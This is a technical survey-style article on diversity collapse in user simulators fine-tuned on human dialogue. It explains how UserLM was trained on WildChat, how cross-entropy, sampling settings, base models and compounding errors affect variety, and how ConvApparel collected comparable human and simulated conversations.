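# Loss of variety in user simulators fine-tuned on human dialogue, and how to measure it

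## What a fine-tuned user simulator is meant to reproduce

A user simulator is a language model that writes the human side of a conversation with an assistant. Developers use simulators to test and train assistants on far more conversations than they could hold with volunteers. Testing with real people is still better, but it is slow, costly and hard to scale, as Meshi, Balog and colleagues observe in *ConvApparel* (2026), a study of simulated shoppers.

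A simulator's behaviour can vary less across conversations than human behaviour does, a failure called diversity collapse. No single conversation reveals it, because each message may look like something a person would type even when a thousand of them together are too alike in length, mood or style. Diversity collapse is one form of distributional distortion, which is any mismatch between simulated and human users as populations.

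Variety matters because different users cause assistants to fail in different ways. In *SWE-DIVE* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write code, simulated users play an Expert Nitpicker, a Mind Changer or a Vague Requester, and these roles expose failures that a single style of user would miss. Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) note in *Sim4IA-Bench* that training and evaluation place different demands on a simulator. An evaluation needs each kind of user in the right proportion. If one real user in twenty is vague but half the simulated ones are, the measured failure rate will be wrong. For training, it matters more that the simulator covers a wide range of behavior. Pietquin and Hastie (2012) argue in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations* that a system learning by trial and error should meet every response a user might give, including those missing from the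 recorded data.

### Prompted and fine-tuned simulators

Meshi and colleagues write the simulator's task as a conditional probability distribution:

P(Uₜ | U₁, A₁, …, Uₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁; C)

Uₜ is the user's message at turn t, the A terms are the assistant's replies, and C is any information the simulator has about the user, such as a goal. Given the conversation so far, the simulator assigns a probability to every possible next message and samples one.

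A prompted simulator is a general model that is instructed to act as a user but has not been trained on user messages. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) use a typical prompt. They tell the model that users make typos, punctuate badly and are lazy because typing takes effort, ask it to spread its information over several turns, and then warn it not to overdo any of this. Even with these instructions, the model still has its habits as an assistant. An option between prompting and fine-tuning, which Meshi and colleagues also tested, retrieves the three most similar human conversations at each turn and adds them to the prompt as examples.

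Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model itself by training it on recorded conversations to predict the human's next message. Meshi and colleagues used unlabelled SFT, in which the model sees only the preceding conversation, with no description of the user or the outcome. The training score evaluates one message at a time, so it can improve without anyone examining the messages as a population.

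### How UserLM learned to be a user

UserLM, the simulator that Naous and colleagues trained, is worth describing in detail because its training recipe is public and later studies often test it. Its training data comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered these conversations by putting two free chatbots online, requiring no account, and asking every visitor to consent to the collection and release of the transcripts. Between April 2023 and May 2024, this produced 1,039,785 public conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses, in 68 languages.

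These users vary widely. Their messages average 296 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), with a standard deviation of 1,609. About 41% of conversations go past a single exchange, and 3.7% go past ten. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, Zhao and colleagues classed 62% of the English ones as creative or assisted writing and only 7% as coding. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged a tenth of all user messages as toxic. A simulator that matched WildChat perfectly would reproduce people who found a free chatbot and agreed to share their chats, and these people may have little in common with a bank's customers.

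Naous and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the 478,498 English conversations, which left 384,336. One prompt template had appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations. Removing such copies is sensible if the aim is natural conversation, but they were real traffic, so removing them changes the human population that the simulator should match.

The researchers then trained a model to produce the user's messages to an assistant, rather than the assistant's replies as in ordinary chatbot training. So that the simulator could be directed to a task, they had GPT-4o read each complete conversation and write a short statement of the user's intent, leaving out the details. In one of the demonstrations they gave GPT-4o, a user asks whether a certain drug causes weight gain, then whether antihistamines do, then how much weight forty days without sugar would take off. The matching intent mentions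 only losing weight and the effect of certain drugs on it. If the intent included every detail, the simulator would merely repeat what it had been told.

A conversation of K turns, where a turn is one user message and one reply, becomes K+1 training examples. The weight-gain conversation has three turns and so gives four:

- From the intent alone, predict the opening question.
- From the intent and one exchange, predict the question about antihistamines.
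- From the intent and two exchanges, predict the question about sugar.
- From the intent and all three exchanges, predict a special token that means the conversation is over.

That last example teaches the model to end the conversation, which prompted simulators do badly. One test measures whether a simulator stops where the real user did, using an F1 score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. The larger UserLM scored 63.5, and a prompted GPT-4o scored 1.4.

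The intent that UserLM receives from the first turn is a mild hindsight label, because GPT-4o writes it after reading the whole conversation. UserLM is therefore not strictly a case of unlabelled SFT.

The researchers split the data by user, as far as IP addresses could identify them, so that nobody's conversations appeared in both the training and test sets. The 343,951 training conversations yielded 1,047,930 examples, about three per conversation, while the 17,943 test conversations yielded 137,224, nearly eight per conversation. If those counts follow the K+1 rule, the test conversations are much longer on average, perhaps because the test set includes a few people with very long chats. Two groups of real users can therefore differ a good deal even before either is compared with a simulator.

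Naous and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Meta's Llama models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. Fine-tuning the assistant versions instead gave worse predictions of human messages. Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives each token of real text. Lower is better, and 1 would mean perfect prediction. Given the intent, the larger model, UserLM-8b, scored 4.33 on unseen WildChat users, while the prompted assistant version of the same Llama model scored 21.40. This is strong evidence that UserLM has learned how people write, but weaker evidence about the conversations it produces by itself, because the model always receives a human-written history in the perplexity test.

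A simulator's output also depends on its settings at generation time. For their simulations of coding and mathematics tasks, Naous and colleagues blocked "I", "You" and "Here" as opening words, disabled the ending token, threw out verbatim repeats, and rejected any message under three words or over 25. They capped the length because longer messages tended to reveal the whole problem at once, but message lengths in those simulations therefore partly reflect the cap. Microsoft's sample code for the model also draws each token only from the most likely ones that together hold 80% of the probability, which cuts off rare wordings. In any comparison, "the simulator" therefore means the trained model together with its settings.

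### Three ways for a population to be wrong

A distribution of behaviour describes what users do and how often they do it. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) call the real users' distribution P and the simulator's Q, and define the problem as measuring the gap between them. Researchers cannot observe P or Q directly, so they compare a sample of real conversations with a sample of simulated ones, using aggregate statistics such as the mean message length or the share of conversations that contain a complaint. Two samples of real users also differ from each other, so careful researchers also measure that difference, as a human-to-human baseline that shows how much of a gap is sampling noise.

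Suppose five people write messages of 5, 10, 15, 30 and 90 words, and three simulators each write five messages for the same tasks. The variance ratio in the last column is the variance of the simulated lengths divided by the variance of the human lengths.

| Population | Message lengths (words) | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5, 10, 15, 30, 90 | 30 | 31 | 1 |
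| Shifted average | 25, 30, 35, 50, 110 | 50 | 31 | 1 |
| Too little spread | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 30 | 7 | 0.05 |
| Too much spread | 1, 2, 3, 4, 140 | 30 | 55 | 3.1 |

Only the simulator with too little spread shows diversity collapse. A check on the mean alone would pass both it and the simulator with too much spread. This matters in practice because averages are the easiest thing to report. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares simulated with real users on words per turn, turns per session, lexical diversity, and the rates of questions and code, each as a simulated-to-real ratio. If such a ratio divides one average by another, it can equal a perfect 1 with almost any spread.

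*Lost in Simulation* (2026) shows the shift in real simulators. Prompted simulators roughly matched human users in the number of turns and the words per turn, but 39.2% of their turns contained a politeness marker such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% for people. The variance ratio is a poor guide for yes-or-no behaviour like this because the variance is p(1−p), where p is the share of turns containing the behaviour, so it changes whenever the share does. Here the ratio is about 1.5, which could be mistaken for greater variety when it reflects only more frequent politeness.

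Showing that a simulator produces too much variety requires a human rate for comparison. In the coding and mathematics simulations, UserLM-8b introduced at least one demand that was absent from the original task in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 1.1% for the GPT-4o simulator. Naous and colleagues count the higher rate as a gain in diversity. They may be right, but they report no rate for real users on the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of this variety real users would show.

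Coverage and precision describe the same concern in terms of particular behaviours. Coverage is how much of human behaviour the simulator produces, and precision is how much of the simulator's behaviour humans also show. Mehri and colleagues, who call coverage recall, associate low coverage with too little variance and low precision with too much. These associations do not always hold, so low coverage alone does not prove collapse. The shifted simulator in the table has exactly the human variance, but its coverage is poor because it never writes a short message, and its precision is poor because its longest message is longer than any the humans wrote.

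### Differences between people and within one person

The spread in users' messages has two components, and a simulator can lose one while keeping the other. Between-user variation is how people differ from one another; for example, some are always terse. Within-user variation is how one person changes from one message or conversation to the next. For any numerical measure, the total variance is the variance of the users' personal averages plus the average of each user's variance around their own average.

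If one user always writes 10-word messages and another always writes 50-word messages, all the variation in length is between users. If two users each alternate between 10 and 50 words, all the variation is within users. The pooled message lengths have the same distribution in both cases, with a mean of 30 and a variance of 400. A simulator could therefore pass a test on pooled messages while in effect simulating the same person every time, as long as that person's messages varied enough.

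*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both components. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked with four models on four kinds of topic, and GPT-4o played each person from a profile of their background and values. The researchers converted the user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and computed the distances between them. As a group, the real people varied more from topic to topic than the simulated ones did. The simulated people also differed far less from one another than the real people did. A statistic comparing the two sets of distances, which runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets that do not overlap, exceeded 0.90 on every kind of topic. The simulator therefore produced too little spread, mostly between users, even with a separate profile for each person. Because it was prompted, these results are not direct evidence about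 fine-tuned simulators.

With UserLM, it is difficult to separate variation between people from variation between conversations. The model receives an intent but no identity, so nothing links two of its conversations to the same simulated person. On the human side, WildChat identifies people only by a hashed IP address, and Zhao and colleagues found that some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyses a later and larger release, treats its user-level results with caution. After filtering, that release has 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of fewer than two each. In most comparisons with WildChat, researchers therefore measure variation between conversations and interpret it as variation between people.

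### An older problem

Researchers began building user simulators for telephone-style booking systems in the mid-1990s, long before large language models. These simulators worked mostly at the level of dialogue acts, meaning what a message does (such as giving a destination or rejecting an offer) apart from its wording. Pietquin and Hastie's survey collects the ways of evaluating them. One score, SUPER, penalises a simulator for acts that real users never perform in the same context and for human acts that it never performs. These two penalties correspond to precision and coverage. Meshi and colleagues base their population-level comparison on this survey.

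Collapse appears in that literature too. In *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005), Schatzmann, Georgila and Young wrote that a simulator should represent the whole user population, "not just an average user", and that one forced to hang up after exactly the average number of turns would score perfectly on average length. They trained three simple statistical simulators on recorded travel bookings, with a "hangup" action, similar to UserLM's ending token, added to the end of every dialogue. They then generated 150 dialogues with each simulator. The best simulator's mean dialogue length was within two turns of the human mean, but the standard deviation was too small in all three.

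Some of that shortfall may have come from the difference in booking systems. The human dialogues came from four different systems, while the simulated users all talked to a single new one, and Schatzmann and colleagues doubted that one system could draw out the same variety.

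## Why training on human dialogue can narrow the output

In theory, fine-tuning on human dialogue should not narrow anything. The training loss is cross-entropy: for each recorded message, take the negative logarithm of the probability that the simulator gave it, then average over the data. Write p(u | c) for the probability that a human sends message u after history c, and q(u | c) for the simulator's probability. With unlimited data, the loss for a given history is

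H(p, q) = −Σ p(u | c) log q(u | c) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where the sum runs over all possible messages. H(p), the entropy of human behaviour, measures how unpredictable people are, and training cannot change it. Training can only reduce the other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution to the simulator's:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(u | c) log [p(u | c) / q(u | c)]

This divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. It is also asymmetric, and the version that SFT minimises heavily penalises missing behaviour. Suppose 10% of users complain at some point. A simulator that complains in 30% of conversations has a divergence of 0.12 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). One that complains in 1% has a divergence of 0.14 nats, and one that never complains has an infinite divergence. A model too small to fit human behaviour exactly should therefore produce too much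 variety rather than too little.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turned this intuition into a bound. They measure diversity by collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical:

C(p) = Σ p(u)²

The collision ratio C(q)/C(p) is 1 when the model is as varied as the humans and 2 when it offers half as many effective choices. (It runs the opposite way to the variance ratio, so here a value above 1 means too little variety.) Their theorem is that

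|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

so a simulator whose loss approaches the human minimum must also approach human diversity. The same bound holds if a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces the exact match.

The guarantee is weaker for dialogue because divergence adds up over the tokens of a message. Two collision probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once the total divergence reaches one nat. At 0.05 nats of error per token, that takes 20 tokens, and user messages in WildChat average 296. The theorem therefore rules out collapse in a perfectly trained simulator but still allows substantial collapse in a good one.

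Practice departs from the ideal in several ways. A simulator may lack information about the person it is playing, developers rarely sample from its unmodified output distribution, training starts from a model that already has its own tendencies, the training data are finite, and the simulator must continue conversations that it partly wrote. Some of these differences can widen the output as well as narrow it.

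### Losing track of who is speaking

Statisticians call the division of variance into within-user and between-user parts the law of total variance. If X is some measure of a conversation, such as the total number of words the user writes, and Z is the user, then

Var(X) = E[Var(X | Z)] + Var(E[X | Z])

A simulator may draw every message from the right overall distribution but fail to keep to the same user from one turn to the next. Its single messages then have the right variety, but its whole conversations lose most of the second term, the variation between users.

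In a constructed population, half the users write 5 words in every turn and half write 45, and every conversation has four turns. Human totals are therefore either 20 or 180 words, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 80. Suppose a simulator writes either 5 or 45 words at each turn, with equal probability and independently of earlier turns. Each turn has a variance of 400, as in the human data, and the mean total is still 100. But the variance of the total is only 1,600, a standard deviation of 40, so the ratio of simulated to human variance is 0.25. Seven in eight simulated conversations have a total that no human in this population produces, and the most common simulated total is 100, the human mean.

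The loss grows with the length of the conversation. Let B be the variance between users in words per turn and W the variance within a user, with each user's turns varying independently around that user's own average. Over T turns the human total has variance T²B + TW, while independent draws give T(B + W). The variance ratio is then

(B + W) / (TB + W)

With no within-user variation this is 1/T, so a ten-turn conversation would keep a tenth of the human variance.

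Real simulators do not draw each message independently, because they condition on the history. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe what the history does by writing the human distribution as a mixture over speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Let z stand for everything about the speaker that the text does not state, such as goals, mood and habits. Before the first message, p(z | c) is broad, and sampling an opening effectively picks a kind of speaker. Once that message is in the history, p(z | c) narrows to the speakers who might have written it. In the constructed population, a single 5-word message identifies a terse user with certainty, so an ideal simulator would write 5 words in every later message and recover the full standard deviation of 80. An identity label is unnecessary if the history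 identifies the speaker and the simulator uses that history perfectly.

A simulator that uses the history imperfectly falls in between. Suppose it keeps the length of its previous message with probability 0.8 and switches otherwise. The standard deviation of the totals is then about 62, which is a large improvement, but the variance ratio is still only 0.6.

Real messages are also less informative than these. A person who writes one short question may be terse by habit or may just have had a short question. Traits such as patience may not show until the assistant makes a mistake. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so its training included no examples of using anything further back in a long conversation. Kang and colleagues point out that a few demographic traits fit many people, so two runs from the same written profile will tend to produce two different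 people. They do not regard this as a model error, but it matters to a developer who wants the same simulated customer to return the following week.

The arithmetic is certain, but there is little evidence that it explains collapse in fine-tuned simulators. Kirk and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of lost differences between people, but they studied a prompted simulator.

### Sampling settings

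A simulator that has learned the human distribution will still be too uniform if developers sample from a narrower one. The usual way to adjust the distribution is to set a temperature T, which replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and lower values favour whatever was already likely.

Suppose a simulator has correctly learned how often people send each of four types of message. The table compares plain sampling with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and with truncated sampling, which keeps only the most likely options needed to reach 80% of the probability. Microsoft's sample code for UserLM uses this 80% cutoff.

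| Message type | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.7 | Truncated at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a request | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Asks a follow-up | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Corrects the assistant | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Complains | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |

At temperature 0.7, complaints fall to less than a third of their human rate. Truncation removes complaints and corrections altogether, a pure loss of coverage. Yet the collision ratio is 1.30 for temperature and 1.22 for truncation, because collision probability depends mostly on the common options. A developer who looked only at the collision ratio would therefore prefer truncation.

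The table simplifies, because both settings act on tokens rather than types of message, which can make their effect worse. Suppose half of all users reply "thanks" and the other half object in fifty equally likely ways, each beginning with a different word. At the first token, "thanks" has a probability of 0.5 and each objection has 0.01. A temperature of 0.7 raises the share of thanks to 84% and cuts objections to 16%. Low temperature makes any behaviour that people word in many ways less common. This shifts the average as well as reducing variety, and someone who saw only the output might mistake the shift for a bias towards politeness learned in training.

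Developers also filter whole messages. Naous and colleagues blocked certain opening words to increase variety, because UserLM-8b used them so often that its messages became repetitive. Theirs is one of the few direct reports of sameness in a fine-tuned simulator. Their 25-word limit, however, reduces variety in length.

Sampling at a temperature below 1 necessarily concentrates each token's distribution. How much that matters for a population of simulated users depends on the model, and general language-model research offers only a warning about comparisons. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled all their models at a temperature of 0.6, although the makers of their base model recommend 1.0. They did this to keep the comparison fair, but every diversity figure they report therefore combines the effects of training and low temperature.

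### The model that training starts from

If a model's output distribution is narrow before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning only partly changes it, some of the narrowness remains. The best evidence comes from UserLM, a user simulator that Naous and colleagues trained at each size from both the base model and its instruction-tuned (assistant) version.

They measured the variety of opening messages by sampling 2,000 of them and scoring how little vocabulary pairs of messages share, where 100 means no shared words. Human openings from PRISM, a separate collection of about 8,000 conversations with chatbots, scored 94.0. The larger simulator scored 94.6 when fine-tuned from the base model and 89.0 when fine-tuned from the assistant. The same assistant, prompted to play a user without fine-tuning, scored 81.3. Fine-tuning the assistant on hundreds of thousands of human conversations therefore closed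 about three fifths of the gap between it and real people, and the proportion was the same for the smaller model.

The simulated openings have moderately less lexical variety than the human ones. This score is a limited measure of collapse, because two messages about different subjects share few words whoever writes them. Other measures suggest that assistant habits persisted more widely. A commercial detector of AI-written text rated human openings 90% likely to be human on average, compared with 80% for the larger simulator when it started from a base model and 57% when it started from an assistant. The simulator that started from an assistant also copied more words from its assigned intent. Its overlap was 8.9%, against 2.7% for the one that started from a base model and 1.7% for people. This copying narrows the output because simulated users with the same intent will repeat the same phrases.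 Starting from a larger assistant did not help. On PRISM, perplexity was 18.45 for the simulator that started from the 1-billion-parameter assistant and 27.25 for the one that started from the 8-billion-parameter assistant.

Kang and colleagues looked at the starting models themselves. They gave base models and their instruction-tuned counterparts the beginnings of real conversations and had each write the next user message. They then computed two perplexities for each model, one on the message the human had actually sent and one on a message the model had written. The second is a measure of self-entropy, or how unpredictable the model's own output is. A model that matched the human distribution would find both equally surprising on average. If it finds its own messages much less surprising than human ones, it is sampling from a narrower range than people do. These are some of the results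 on WildChat:

| Model | Version | Perplexity on human messages | Perplexity on its own messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Post-trained | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-24B | Base | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Mistral-24B | Instruction-tuned | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 5.3 | 9.5 |

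The post-trained Qwen models show the narrowing clearly, with lower perplexity on their own text than on human text. The gap is wider on Reddit threads, where the post-trained Qwen3-14B has a perplexity of 86 on human comments and 3.3 on its own. But the instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama models do not fit the pattern on WildChat, where they have higher perplexity on their own messages than on human ones.

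The base models also don't quite show the "near-parity" that Kang and colleagues describe. On WildChat, the base models' messages have up to two and a half times the perplexity of human ones, which suggests too much spread. Some of this gap may come from the material, because the perplexity pools all tokens. Long messages therefore dominate it, and long messages to a chatbot often contain pasted or repeated text that is easy to predict. Still, the gap is a reason to expect that a simulator trained lightly from a base model could be too varied.

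Another measure does separate the base models from the instruction-tuned ones on WildChat. Kang and colleagues sampled eight messages for each conversation history and computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many of the eight differ in meaning. Every base model scored about 6, while the instruction-tuned models ranged from 3.3 to 5.5. Exact duplicates were removed first, so the true difference may be larger. But each history has only one human reply, so there is no human score to compare with, and 6 might be too high.

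These instruction-tuned models were only prompted, so the figures describe an assistant-based simulator before fine-tuning. The UserLM comparison is a better guide to its output after fine-tuning.

Karouzos and colleagues traced how assistants become so uniform by studying Olmo 3, a family of general language models whose makers released a checkpoint after every stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. By the end of post-training, two versions of the assistant retained 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity, while a version trained only by reinforcement learning, with no SFT, retained 93%. The answers converged in meaning even though their vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more so. A user simulator with the same problem would produce users who make the same request in many different wordings.

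### Too little data, or data that are too narrow

The cross-entropy argument applies to the whole human population, but training uses only a sample of it. Apart from a few common openings, almost every history in a dialogue dataset appears once, with one recorded reply. For that history alone, the loss is lowest when the simulator gives the recorded reply a probability of 1. *SED-SFT* (2026), which proposes a modified training loss, describes cross-entropy as pushing a model toward the single recorded path and so causing collapse. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that SFT leaves reasoning models with low entropy before reinforcement learning begins.

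Both works concern general language models, and the argument about a single path is incomplete. A model cannot store a separate answer for every history, so it has to use the same parameters for similar ones. When people respond differently to similar histories, the model minimises average loss by assigning each response a probability proportional to how often people gave it. The model can memorise individual responses when the dataset is small relative to the model or when training repeats it many times. Loss then keeps falling on the training conversations while rising on unseen ones.

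Skobelev and colleagues worked out what a finite sample does on average. If training were repeated on many different samples, the expected collision ratio for a given history would be

E[R] = 1 + (V + ‖b‖² + 2p·b) / C(p)

V is the variance of the fitted probabilities from one training run to another, and b is the bias, the difference between the average fitted distribution and the human one. V and ‖b‖² can never be negative, so they can only add to collapse. Suppose people choose each of two replies half the time, and small samples lead half the training runs to a 70/30 split and the other half to 30/70. The average over runs matches the human split, so b is zero. But a developer uses only one run, and in every run two simulated users agree 58% of the time, compared with 50% for people.

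The remaining term, 2p·b, can be positive or negative. It is negative when the fitted model puts too little probability on the replies that people favour, as happens when a model starts with a very flat distribution and is undertrained. The term can then outweigh the other two terms and leave the model's replies too varied.

To test which effect is stronger, Skobelev and colleagues created two artificial languages with known probabilities. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes. Models that started from random weights produced output that was too varied at the smallest sample sizes and too uniform at most of the others. Models that started with a strong preference for a few common tokens produced far too uniform output when data were scarce, with an average collision ratio of about 4.5 after 500 training sequences.

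They then fine-tuned four language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on human answers to three large opinion surveys. The models received a respondent's demographic group and a question, and chose one of the listed answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave answers that were too uniform, with median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level, but a small amount of training made its answers more uniform. On one survey, its ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before coming back down. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, all four models had medians within 10% of the human level on every survey.

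Those last figures come from models whose training stopped early, when the loss on held-out data was lowest. But repeated passes did no lasting harm, since every median was between 0.99 and 1.02 after three full passes over the largest training sets. A slight narrowing remained, with ratios of 1.03 to 1.08, when the comparison was with respondents whose answers were not used to train the models or monitor training.

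This is good evidence that SFT can restore human variety, but the task is much easier than dialogue. A survey answer is one choice from a short list, and many respondents answer the same question, so 3,000 is not a good estimate of how many conversations a user simulator needs. The same researchers also fine-tuned the models on human solutions to programming problems, which are closer to dialogue in length. Before training, the two Gemma models were too uniform and the two Qwen models too varied. After training on the full dataset, all four medians were closer to the human level.

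Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that standard SFT inherently reduces diversity. They fine-tuned six general models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, and used Self-BLEU to measure how many phrases a model's answers to the same prompt have in common. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher values meaning more repetition. Self-BLEU rose in eleven of twelve comparisons, often steeply. It went from 12.7 to 44.5 for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model given short writing instructions.

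The two findings are compatible because they have different baselines. Klypa and Cherednichenko compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, while Skobelev and colleagues compare it with the people it should imitate. A base model asked to follow an instruction often wanders off the subject, so its answers are varied but poor. Quality scores in the Alpaca experiment did rise after SFT in all twelve comparisons. A drop in variety from the base model's level might bring the model closer to human variety or take it below. Determining which happened requires a comparison with humans, which is also the comparison that matters for a user simulator.

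Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety was lost mistakes by measuring diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained. On one set of programming problems, only 38% did. The loss of mistakes is a weaker defence of lost variety in user simulators, because they should reproduce users' vague requests, wrong turns and changes of subject.

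Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of variety to the model neglecting rare patterns in the new data and forgetting what it knew before. They show that a loss function designed against each cause preserves more variety than cross-entropy does. This is suggestive, but a loss function that merely discouraged confident predictions might do the same. A user simulator that neglects rare patterns stops producing unusual users. Forgetting does harm if the simulator loses its knowledge of how varied people are, but it helps if the simulator forgets how to be an assistant.

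The breadth of the training data matters as well as the amount. One line of Olmo 3 models went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, and lost 62% of the base model's diversity at that stage. A second line was trained on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, and its diversity was 38% below the base model's. The second line started from the first, so it was partly recovering from an earlier collapse, which makes the two hard to compare. But a shortage of examples cannot explain the 62% loss. Cross-entropy trains a model to reproduce the population in its data, which in this case was only two models. A company that fine-tuned a simulator on the chats of a few hundred volunteers would face a similar problem, however many messages each of them wrote.

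For user simulators, the evidence on how training-set size affects variety comes mainly from *DIAL* (2025), a method for training simulators to hold realistic multi-turn conversations. *DIAL* compares fine-tuned simulators with real users on the share of distinct two-word sequences, the share of distinct three-word sequences, and the ratio of different words to total words. All three measures improved as the training set grew from 10,000 to 40,000 samples, which *DIAL* attributes to the model learning to draw on the conversation so far. It describes the overall effect of SFT on lexical diversity as non-monotonic, meaning that more training data did not always bring more variety. A simulator trained on a few thousand messages may therefore be at its least varied, and a measurement at one training-set size is a poor guide to variety at another.

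### Errors that build up over turns

A user simulator is trained on conversation histories that a human helped to write, but in use it continues from its own earlier messages and the replies to them. Small errors at each turn can then add up to a large error over a conversation.

The decision to stop is the simplest case. Suppose real users have a 0.25 chance of ending the conversation after each turn. The number of turns has a mean of 1/0.25 = 4 and a variance of (1 − 0.25)/0.25² = 12. If a simulator stops with a probability of 0.30 instead, the mean falls to 3.3 and the variance to 7.8, which gives a variance ratio of 0.65. This error adds only about 0.006 nats per decision to the cross-entropy loss, while UserLM-8b's loss on a single token of human text is about 1.5 nats.

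The variance falls mainly because the average conversation is shorter. The standard deviation is 87% of the mean for the human conversations and 84% for the simulated ones, so relative to their average length, the simulated conversations vary nearly as much as real ones. Compounding can also widen the distribution. If the error is the same size in the other direction, giving a stopping probability of 0.20, the mean is 5 turns, the variance is 20 and the variance ratio is 1.7.

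If the simulator talks to the same assistant as the humans did, the divergence between whole human conversations and whole simulated ones equals the sum of the divergences at each user turn, averaged over human histories. The assistant adds nothing to this sum because it responds to a given history in the same way whether a human or the simulator wrote the user turns. Training reduces the per-turn divergences, but they add up over the conversation, and a total of one nat is enough to make the bound on diversity useless.

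That accounting no longer holds with a different assistant, and developers usually want a simulator to test a new one. The new assistant's replies may lead to histories unlike any in the training data, where training has not corrected the simulator's errors. One possible result is a loop, in which a dull message becomes part of the history and makes another dull message more likely. Naous and colleagues saw an extreme form of this in UserLM-8b, which occasionally repeated an earlier message word for word. Such loops leave too little variation within a conversation, but they could produce too much across conversations if one simulated user gets stuck on short messages and another on long ones.

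*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) presents evidence for the widening. The paper fine-tunes a simulator on human conversations with nine shopping assistants from the ConvApparel data, then runs it with four assistants that were not in the training data. It divides the variance in simulated users' total word count by the variance in human users' total word count, separately for conversations of two, three, four, five, and six or more turns. The paper's theory predicts that variance will explode as conversations lengthen, and the paper reports rapid growth from step to step.

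Word counts are only a proxy for the quantity in their theorem, which is how much more or less likely a whole conversation becomes when the assistant changes. But grouping conversations by number of turns removes the effect of stopping too early or too late. The remaining differences in word count depend on how much users write per turn and how consistently they keep it up, as in the example of the terse and wordy users. In that example, a simulator that did not keep to one user's style throughout a conversation produced totals that were too similar, whereas one that exaggerates its own earlier style would produce totals that are too far apart.

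## Collecting human and simulated conversations that can be compared

A difference between human and simulated conversations is evidence about the simulator only if the two sets differ in little besides who wrote the user's side. Most of the work of ensuring this comes before the statistical analysis. ConvApparel, the dataset of shopping conversations, is a good example, though not in every detail.

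### How ConvApparel collected its conversations

Meshi and colleagues paid 897 people to shop for clothes by chatting with an assistant that showed up to 12 products after each message. The researchers gave each person four tasks, such as finding footwear or outerwear, and told them to shop as if for themselves, take as many turns as they normally would and leave whenever they liked. This produced 4,146 conversations with 14,736 turns, or about three and a half turns per conversation.

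Meshi and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of tasks to a helpful assistant and 20% to a deliberately poor one. They prompted the poor assistant to misread keywords subtly, ask tangential questions and offer irrelevant facts, and they gave it a worse product search. They warned participants that the system was an experimental prototype that might perform badly, but did not tell them that there were two versions. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference between the two groups of human conversations comes from the assistant.

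The poor assistant also provokes behaviour that is rare with a helpful one. Participants' frustration ratings averaged 0.16 with the poor assistant and 0.06 with the helpful one. A simulator that never expressed frustration could pass a test that used only the helpful assistant.

After each conversation, the participants rated it themselves, going back turn by turn to tick feelings such as "satisfied" or "confused" and say how likely they were to buy something. Waiting until the end avoided interrupting the conversation, but meant that participants had to rely on memory. Researchers can check an LLM judge against these ratings. Simulated users have no such ratings, so researchers still have to apply the same judge to human and simulated conversations when comparing mood.

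### Holding out whole users

If one person's conversations appear in both the training data and the test data, a simulator can memorise that person's habits and seem to have learned how people vary. Researchers should therefore put all of a person's conversations in either the training data or the test data. In ConvApparel, reserving a fifth of the participants for testing would provide about 180 people and 830 conversations for the comparison.

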